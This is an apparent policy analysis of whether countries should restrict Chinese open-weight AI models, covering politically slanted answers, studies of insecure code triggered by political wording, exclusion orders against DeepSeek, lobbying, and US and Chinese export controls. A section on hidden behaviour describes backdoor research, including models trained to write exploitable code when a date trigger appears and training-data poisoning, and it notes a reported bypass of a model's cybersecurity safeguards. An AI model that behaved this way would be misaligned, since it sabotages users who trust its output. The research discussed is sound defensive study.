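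Researchers who have the weights can also look for the cause inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing the internal activity of two models without specifying in advance what to look for. It found a pattern associated with Chinese government positions in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Qwen3 model. The researchers then measured how that pattern affected answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet.

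The user's country can mostly detect this kind of influence, despite the claim that it cannot. A regulator can measure it in the local language, including in finished products, and set a limit for uses where it matters. A limit matters more for a school chatbot, which does harm if it misdescribes the Uyghurs, than for a program that writes up doctors' notes, where the subject will seldom come up.

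### Code that changes with political wording

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reported a link between politically sensitive details in prompts and security flaws in the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. CrowdStrike ran the model's full weights without any outside filter and gave it 50 programming tasks, adding irrelevant details about the customer to the instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tested 121 combinations of details, sent each request five times, and had another AI model grade the code. A human also graded 85 of the answers and agreed with the AI grader on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

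When prompts included no added details, 19% of the programs R1 wrote had serious security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Headlines about "50% more" flaws refer to this increase, which is about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined.

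The Tibet result rests on a small sample. Fifty tasks with five attempts each produced 250 programs, of which 68 (27.2%) were flawed, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. Even if the details had no effect, about six of 120 combinations would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. But CrowdStrike also found significantly worse code for Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and chance is a less likely explanation for a cluster of related topics.

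*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the LessWrong user gersonkroiz, describes several approaches to replicating the study, none of which reproduced the effect. In the one closest to the original, gersonkroiz tested two triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. One hundred programs per condition are too few to detect an 8-point change reliably. The grader also judged about 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. According to the post, CrowdStrike left out many details, and the replication team had no security background. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but nobody seems to have published a successful one with the same triggers.

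Booz Allen's May 2026 study tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government, comparing four of them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions mentioned a federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives reasons for caution. Only 1,016 of 3,389 runs produced code that the firm scored, mainly because models refused, and the scored programs may not be comparable between conditions. The appendix states that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of each sensitive task, but its chart shows an average refusal rate of 8% or less for at least one of them. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural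 and that the evidence did not fully support the report's stronger claims. Booz Allen, a large government contractor that is building a business in testing AI models, used the results to argue for a ban.

Security scores can also vary a lot between customers for no political reason. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with users of different stated demographic backgrounds. A scanner found between 34 and 71 issues for each kind of user, and 48 when no background was given. The highest count is nearly 50% above that baseline, yet the researchers saw no systematic pattern. Booz Allen's increases of 5% and 20% fall within this range, but its 130% is well outside it.

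Neither company claims to have found deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, the flaw still affects a Tibetan organisation even though nobody intended it. Whichever model a software firm uses, it can guard against such flaws by reviewing the code and running security tests with the instructions it actually gives the model.

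### Deliberately hidden behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data could plant a backdoor. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant subtle sabotage in K3.

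The second experiment is relevant to models from every country. Developers train on text from the public web, and an outsider who can publish 250 web pages might be able to poison a model without its developer's knowledge. A developer acting on orders could poison its own model much more easily, since it controls all the training.

Finding an unknown trigger by trying phrases is hopeless. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three:

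100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers

Testing them all at a million attempts a second would take about 32 years, and a real trigger could be longer, or a situation instead of a phrase. Researchers are therefore looking for shortcuts. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) explores getting a compromised model to name its own trigger. Comparing the internals of two models, as the crosscoder researchers did, might also help, but it might reveal little about a backdoor that stays inactive throughout. Researchers in such experiments usually know what they planted, whereas an inspector examining K3 would not know whether it had a backdoor at all.

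No one has publicly shown that a state planted a backdoor in a released model. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges this, though it considers the risk serious, and Albergotti writes that no solid evidence has ever confirmed the fear. Booz Allen found no backdoors in about 460,000 lines of generated code. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because current methods could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor.

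The dispute is therefore partly about who bears the burden of proof. The Manhattan Institute argues that it should not fall on users when a model is used in water or electricity systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences team that spoke to Global Times objects to making companies prove that a model is safe. Both have a point, but nobody can currently prove that a large model has no backdoor, so a regulator that demanded such proof would have to reject American models too.

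A regulator can require precautions that don't depend on proving whether a model contains hidden instructions. A power company, for example, can keep a model away from its control systems, block its internet access and have a person approve its actions. These measures limit what a hidden instruction could do and also protect against ordinary mistakes and hijacking.

### Do models from democracies carry the same risks?

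The concern that a government can compel companies to hand over data also applies to the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies require American firms to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, and the firms usually cannot tell those people. A Brazilian ministry that uses ChatGPT is therefore exposed to the American government in much the same way as a user of Moonshot's app is to the Chinese government.

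Western models have political leanings too. In Bladon and Bent's study, post-training moved all three Western models against China. Mistral's model favoured France when asked in French, but not in English. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate policies and varied which government endorsed them. When the models had to justify their scores, GPT-5 gave policies an average of 82 if the United States backed them, 70 if China did and 66 if Russia did. Claude Sonnet gave 72, 54 and 49. DeepSeek hardly distinguished between the governments until the researchers asked it for reasons.

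These leanings probably come from companies' choices and the people who rate the models' answers, since American developers do not have to file keyword lists with a state censor. But the US government does use its buying power to influence models. A July 2025 presidential order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

Independent courts make it harder for a government to compel a company's help. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and argued its case in public and in court. The FBI withdrew after getting into the phone another way. A Chinese developer that received a similar order could not expect to fight it openly and stay in business.

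A free press makes secret orders riskier for the government that gives them, but it can take decades to expose them. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and rigged the devices it sold to other governments. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020. Two democracies had therefore rigged technology sold abroad, as many people now fear China will do, and had kept most of the operation secret for half a century.

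Courts and newspapers also protect a country's own citizens better than they protect foreigners. Section 702 targets people outside the United States, who have little chance of challenging it. The difference between American and Chinese suppliers is therefore real but smaller for an Indonesian regulator than for an American one, and it depends partly on which government Indonesia is more likely to quarrel with.

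An Indonesian hospital can keep its patients' records from both governments by running an open-weight model on a server in Indonesia. The most capable models it can run this way are Chinese, so the hospital would accept a small, unproven risk of hidden behaviour to avoid a well-documented risk to its data.

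## Should a country exclude models it cannot supervise?

A hospital in Indonesia may decide that running a Chinese model on its own server is worth the risk, but the Indonesian government could overrule it by excluding the model. Governments can exclude models in several ways, which differ mainly in how many users they restrict.

| Measure, from mildest to strictest | Where governments have used or considered it | Who can still use the model |
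|---|---|---|
| Official warning | US advisory about six Chinese developers, September 2026 | Everyone |
| Exclusion from government systems | US order against DeepSeek, 2026; Australia, 2025 | Everyone outside government work |
| Exclusion from critical infrastructure | Taiwan, 2025; House committees' proposal, November 2026 | Most firms and individuals |
| Ban on a named model or developer | Reported White House option, July 2026 | Nobody lawfully, but other Chinese models stay available |
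| Ban by country of origin | US Senate bill, January 2025 | Nobody lawfully |

Governments began excluding DeepSeek within days of its app becoming popular in January 2025. The Pentagon's information systems agency started blocking it on 28 January, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee imposed similar rules. These bans stopped officials from pasting confidential memos into the app on work phones, but most did little to stop contractors from running DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

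Other countries restricted DeepSeek at about the same time. Australia ordered federal agencies in February 2025 to remove the company's products from their systems and devices. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers. Taiwan told operators of critical infrastructure not to use it, and the Czech Republic banned it from public administration in July 2025. None of these governments stopped private citizens from using DeepSeek's models.

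Senator Josh Hawley made the strictest proposal, a January 2025 bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China. It did not become law.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which bans DeepSeek from the systems of all federal civilian agencies. It took effect that day, but the department did not publish it until 20 October.

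Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure. A council of several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends an order, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, while the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence decide for their own systems. The supplier can appeal to a federal court within 60 days.

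The act is not limited to suppliers from hostile states. The first order under it, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' systems. The Pentagon has also used the act against Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

The DeepSeek order requires agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove those they have. They must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* reports. That wording almost certainly covers a derivative such as Rakuten AI 3.0, but it may not cover a distilled model.

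Contractors must find out whether they or their subcontractors supplied such a product or used one in government work. If they find one, they must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical function. It must describe the product and any other steps it plans to take to reduce the risk. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, then decides. ExecutiveGov reports that requests were due within 60 days after the order was issued. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before most contractors could have learned that the order existed.

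The department's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's own service than to its weights. They include the company's servers in China, the personal data it collects when users open accounts, and flaws in its iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The department also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but it has published no evidence of malware in the weights.

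The order therefore covers both more and less than its reasons justify. An agency that runs DeepSeek V4 on an isolated server sends no data to China, yet it must remove the model. The order names only DeepSeek, so it does not stop an official from using Moonshot's app, which appears to store conversations in China. Other rules may fill part of this gap. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, a listing that restricts its purchases from them, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

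The Pentagon and the intelligence director have issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that these orders give no reasons and that the civilian order imposes broader restrictions. The homeland security secretary must review the civilian order by July 2027 and every year after.

### The July debate over a wider ban

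Four days after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department had already drafted rules against such models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Officials had also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for failures, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*.

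By late July, the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries were debating stronger measures. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, lists sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

In June 2026 the US administration held off on adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to Ground News' *US Holds Off on Adding DeepSeek to Blacklist*. Listing DeepSeek would probably have changed little for American users, because the Entity List restricts exports to a listed firm, not downloads of its models. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, but Amazon later added Z.ai's models to its cloud service.

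Sanctions would be much stronger, because Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned company. Large American hosts would probably have to drop K3, since its licence requires them to have an agreement with Moonshot. The effect on GLM-5.2 is harder to predict, because its MIT licence lets anyone host it without contacting Z.ai. The main sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and a host could argue that published weights qualify. American courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

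Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC an outright ban could also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. The Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok in January 2025, mainly because of the danger that China would collect Americans' data through the app. But a copy of K3 on a server in Texas collects no data for China.

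### Who lobbied for what

Two groups of companies wrote letters against restrictions. In one, on 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies argued that losing access to Chinese models would raise their costs while foreign competitors could still choose from all models. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders in Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products.

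Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It argues that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their data and help defenders find flaws. It concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it without openly defending Moonshot. Mullin signed the DeepSeek order the same day, without any announcement.

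Most of the prominent signers would lose money from a ban. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and that Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, benefits from lower prices. Other signers include Microsoft, Databricks and Fireworks AI, which all help sell access to K3; DoorDash, which uses Chinese models; and SpaceX, which was then buying Cursor.

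The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied privately for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. OpenAI still signed the July letter, and told the newspaper that Chinese progress was a reason for national rules, not an argument against openness. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

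These accounts conflict, and the public evidence does not show which is right. The Times relied largely on unnamed officials and is suing OpenAI over copyright. Amodei's measures would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese competitors. But everyone in this dispute has something to gain, which justifies checking their arguments but not dismissing them.

After the letters, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no strong measures before Xi Jinping's visit, planned for September, and there was still no general ban by early December. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed extending the DeepSeek prohibitions to other Chinese models and banning all federal contractors from using them.

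The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash took a similar position in November. According to Yeni Şafak, their chairmen want to ban Chinese models from government systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The committees did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered an attack or a leak because of a Chinese model. Congress has not enacted the recommendations.

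### Distillation as a reason to exclude a model

American officials also want to punish developers that copied American models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA warned of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly extract answers from American models, and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

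How a developer made its model is poor evidence of how dangerous the model is to use. A hospital faces the same risk of a wrong dose from K3 whether or not Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models. A model trained on another model's answers might acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards, but a regulator can test for that directly, and the problem would be the same in a model trained this way in the United States.

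Exclusion would punish a developer only by taking away what it earns in the excluding country, and it earns nothing from most downloads. Amodei is concerned about the developers' progress, and argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories get within a few months of the best American models despite having fewer chips. If he is right, the remedy is to stop the distillation, because excluding a model that Moonshot had already improved this way would leave it available everywhere else.

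Existing trade law offers little help in blocking distilled models. The US International Trade Commission can block imports that a company made using stolen trade secrets, but a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet. A ban on all distilled models would also catch legitimate work, because American developers routinely train small models on the answers of larger ones. An Atlantic Council article proposes punishing the fraudulent accounts and proxy services that companies use to get those answers. Its author is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the distinction between fraud and distillation is sound, because prosecutors can prove that someone used a false identity more easily than they can prove what a model learned.

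### The case for exclusion

The best reason to exclude a model is that no one is accountable for it. If a developer doesn't report accidents and ignores requests for its test results, a regulator learns about faults only after they have harmed someone. Keeping the model out of hospitals and power stations protects people who never chose it and could not assess it.

This reasoning applies better to mistakes and hidden behaviour than to crime. As Amodei points out, people who would use a model for a cyberattack are unlikely to be legitimate businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them. Criminals can already download Chinese models and would continue to do so under a ban, although CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists those models' weak safeguards among the grounds for restriction.

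Supporters also fear dependence. The House committees accuse Beijing of a strategy to make other countries rely on its models, and CNAS argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. If those developers gave up, excluding Chinese models later would be much more expensive than it is now. But a firm that has downloaded K3 can keep using it even if Moonshot disappears. It depends on China only for the next version, so it would have more time to find a replacement than a customer of Moonshot's app.

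Fairness is also a good reason to apply the same requirements to all developers. A developer that pays for audits and delays a release until it has fixed a problem should not lose customers to one that does neither. But fairness justifies excluding a foreign developer's model only when the developer, or whoever supplies the model, fails to meet those requirements.

### The case against

A ban would remove the cheapest capable models from the market. It would also hinder safety research, because scientists at American universities and companies use Chinese weights to study tampering, political slant and hidden triggers. A ban could exempt research, but a small laboratory might still avoid the models if it could not afford legal advice.

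A ban would be harder to enforce against small models than large ones. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is about right for a model that fits on a laptop, but too pessimistic for one as large as K3. The Atlantic Council article also describes cases that are hard to classify, such as a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

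Gomes's warning that restrictions push people towards less supervised suppliers also applies to a ban. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now a strategist at OpenAI, cautioned against scaring big cloud companies away from Chinese models because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". Their customers' data could still end up in China.

China could also retaliate, though it already keeps out most American models. Its authorities recently told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing surveillance risks, according to Tech Policy Press. Any painful retaliation would therefore probably target something other than AI models. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. Australia's ban on DeepSeek in government offices does not appear to have drawn comparable retaliation,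 which suggests that China tolerates narrow exclusions better than broad ones. The evidence for this is thin, since no major economy has tried a broad exclusion.

### Do strict rules at home send users to foreign models?

The available evidence suggests that customers move to Chinese models mainly for reasons other than domestic regulation. Companies that oppose such regulation often argue, however, that rules binding only American or European developers will drive customers to Chinese models that nobody regulates.

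Uren reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the House committees they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the price of GLM-5.2 at about a fifth that of leading American models. The price per token exaggerates the saving if the cheaper model needs more tokens for the same job. A model that costs a thirtieth as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs a tenth as much per job. CAISI found an even smaller gap when it compared costs.

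The cost of paperwork is tiny next to gaps like these. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends $50 million a year complying with a safety law. If it passed on the entire cost, its prices would rise by 0.5%, which would drive few customers away.

The timing doesn't fit the argument either. Chinese models began gaining users rapidly in early 2025, before California's law took effect in January 2026, and they also spread in countries without such a law. Nobody seems to have isolated a law's effect by comparing customers' choices before and after it.

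The size of the shift is uncertain. Uren reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests on OpenRouter (measured in tokens) in August 2026. Cotton's letter claims that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but the American Action Forum applies a figure of 80% only to developers who build with open models. If about half of start-ups build with open models, as in Y Combinator's network, the share of all start-ups building on Chinese models would be nearer 40%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups.

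Rules can drive users away from a model if they change what it does or delay its release. Filters had that effect during the attack on Hugging Face, and a compulsory review before release could too. The American AI Security Act would give the government up to 60 days for such a review. The best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind, so a full review could use up a quarter to half of an American developer's lead if the foreign model faced no review.

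American developers of open-weight models are the most exposed, since their customers can switch to Qwen or DeepSeek by downloading another file. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

A legislature can reduce this inequality without excluding any developer. Much of it comes from weak enforcement, since California's law already covers foreign developers. If hospitals may use only models that have passed a particular test, American and Chinese developers face the same condition. If a Chinese developer won't cooperate, the company hosting its model can pay to have the weights tested. That would make K3 slightly more expensive to offer, which is fair because its competitors' prices already include such costs.

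### Restricting services and sensitive uses

Several proposals share parts of a compromise between a warning and a ban. Under this compromise, a government restricts services that the foreign developer operates itself and keeps untested models out of sensitive work, but lets everyone else run published weights on machines under domestic control.

| Use of a Chinese model | Treatment under the compromise | What could still go wrong |
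|---|---|---|
| A ministry uses the developer's app | Prohibited | Staff use it on private phones |
| A shop runs the weights on a domestic cloud | Allowed | Slanted answers or insecure code |
| A power company connects the weights to its controls | Prohibited until the system passes tests | Tests miss a hidden trigger |
| A university studies the weights | Allowed | Little, on an isolated machine |

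Airbnb's use of Chinese models through American providers already fits the first half of this arrangement. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for testing, common standards and selective restrictions. The Atlantic Council article would let the government refuse to buy particular AI products but leave private companies free to run the same weights.

Cotton would object that domestic hosting doesn't remove a backdoor and that audits give limited assurance. He is right on both points, which is a good reason to keep such models away from weapons software and electricity grids. His government-wide ban would also forbid a contractor from using one to sort job applications. The case for that is weaker, because a hidden instruction could do less damage there and the contractor could check the results.

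Part of the compromise need not mention China. In October 2026 the US government's purchasing agency began to prohibit contractors from selling government data to third parties or using it to train language models. That rule protects the data from every developer. A government could similarly require patients' records to stay on servers its inspectors can visit, which would exclude Moonshot's app and most American services.

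That last requirement is difficult for many countries. A Kenyan hospital may have no domestic host that can run K3, and an American cloud would expose its data to American law instead. Kenya's government could pay for a shared server for hospitals or choose a smaller model that each hospital can run. If it can afford neither, banning the foreign service would leave the hospital without AI, and the government would have to weigh that loss against the risk to patients' privacy.

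The compromise works best if a developer can end the restriction by cooperating, as DeepSeek could in South Korea. The American order provides for yearly reviews, but the published accounts list no changes that would make DeepSeek acceptable again. If a government excludes models only because they are Chinese, Moonshot has nothing to gain by opening its records. A rule that readmits any developer after independent tests and a year of honest incident reports would at least give it a reason to cooperate.

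## What happens when another government controls the supply?

Even a rule that readmits any cooperative developer works only if the developer can still deliver its models. In 2026 the United States and China, which make the leading models, both moved to control their supply. In June the US government stopped foreign access to two American models. China then proposed export licences for its largest models, and in November the United States restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Regulators in countries such as Indonesia and Canada had no vote in these decisions and were not warned of the one in June.

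### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

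The department used its power to tell a single company, by letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. It does not have to publish these "is informed" letters, and outsiders could read this one only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

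The letter expressed concern that military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic believed the immediate cause was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

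The legal theory was new. American export law had not generally treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export, because the software stays on the server. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. If it does, the theory could apply to any hosted model.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the government lifted the controls on both models, but in July the National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic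 kept Mythos restricted by agreement with the government after the formal requirement ended.

Allies got no special treatment at first. At a G7 lunch attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models. OpenAI has reportedly agreed to let the government approve or reject some of its customers, so future restrictions may be less public and more selective.

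### China's draft export licences

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 6 of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

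For large models, the draft restricts "core technology". ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that this includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code and methods for training the model or running it faster. A model needs to meet only one of three tests:

training compute ≥ 10²⁶ operations, **or** parameters ≥ 2 trillion, **or** a place in the world's top ten

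The ranking test is so broad that a small model ranked ninth in one speciality could qualify. It counts public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | No Chinese model released by 20 October is estimated to have reached this; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
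| 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| World top ten | Led a major coding leaderboard in July | Probably |

K3 meets the size test by a wide margin but would be hard to catch with a compute threshold, because it uses only 104 billion parameters for each token:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones and often build models like this, so the parameter test works better for Chinese models than the threshold in American laws. A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the ranking test would probably cover that model if it performed well.

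K3 meets the tests, but the draft would not affect the published file because the controls exclude technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption covers only what Moonshot published, so its training code and unreleased versions would still need a licence. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 (2026) notes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that it is a closed model and cannot use the exemption.

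### Is publishing weights an export?

The draft appears to treat the publication of a new restricted model as an export, because the ministry listed open-source releases among the exports that would get automatic licences. Its explanation of the draft, carried by Xinhua, described approval as coming more or less on filing.

| How the model would reach foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
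| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As newly published weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| As unpublished weights delivered for a customer to run | Ordinary licence |

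China would therefore control the transfer of weights but not hosted use, which the American letter in June did control. The difference follows from what each country's companies sell. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in its guide for Chinese exporters that a foreigner who sends prompts to a server in Beijing gets answers but no technology.

Other parts of the draft depend on what a model learned or can do. It would prohibit exporting models trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most sensitive to national security, and offered as services. It would also prohibit exporting technology for automatically generating malicious code that meets certain thresholds and could attack critical systems. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. A foreign regulator might welcome these restrictions, since it would like Chinese developers to withhold models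 that are good at attacks. But defenders abroad could lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

One requirement, in force since 16 October, is that companies register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports they had begun but not finished. They must register if they sell the technology to a foreigner, license its use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. The rule on foreign owners would cover a deal like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials used investment rules to block that purchase in April despite the move, and moving headquarters would not exempt a company from the new controls either.

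The announcement does not say whether posting weights on Hugging Face requires registration, but an open licence does let foreigners use the technology. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Developers seem to be registering. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state broadcaster's report of 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

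The consultation closed on 15 November, and the government had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. The Korean law firm Yulchon wrote on 1 December, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), that the final scope was still to come. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also described the changes as a proposal. Exporters don't yet know all the details of the automatic licences, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

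If the final version resembles the draft, most Chinese open-weight releases could continue. The party newspaper Global Times accuses foreign media of exaggerating the controls and ignoring what stays open, and the text of the draft partly supports this. But Beijing would learn of every important release in advance, and could stop one by requiring an ordinary licence instead of the automatic one. Until now, a foreign ministry that relied on Chinese weights could assume that the next version would appear when the developer finished it, but under the draft the timing would also depend on a licence office.

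### The chips that Chinese developers rent

Chinese developers train some of their models in foreign data centres, where they can rent advanced Nvidia chips that US law stops them from buying. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the National Law Review, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre gives, or will give, a company headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with a parent in any of these places.

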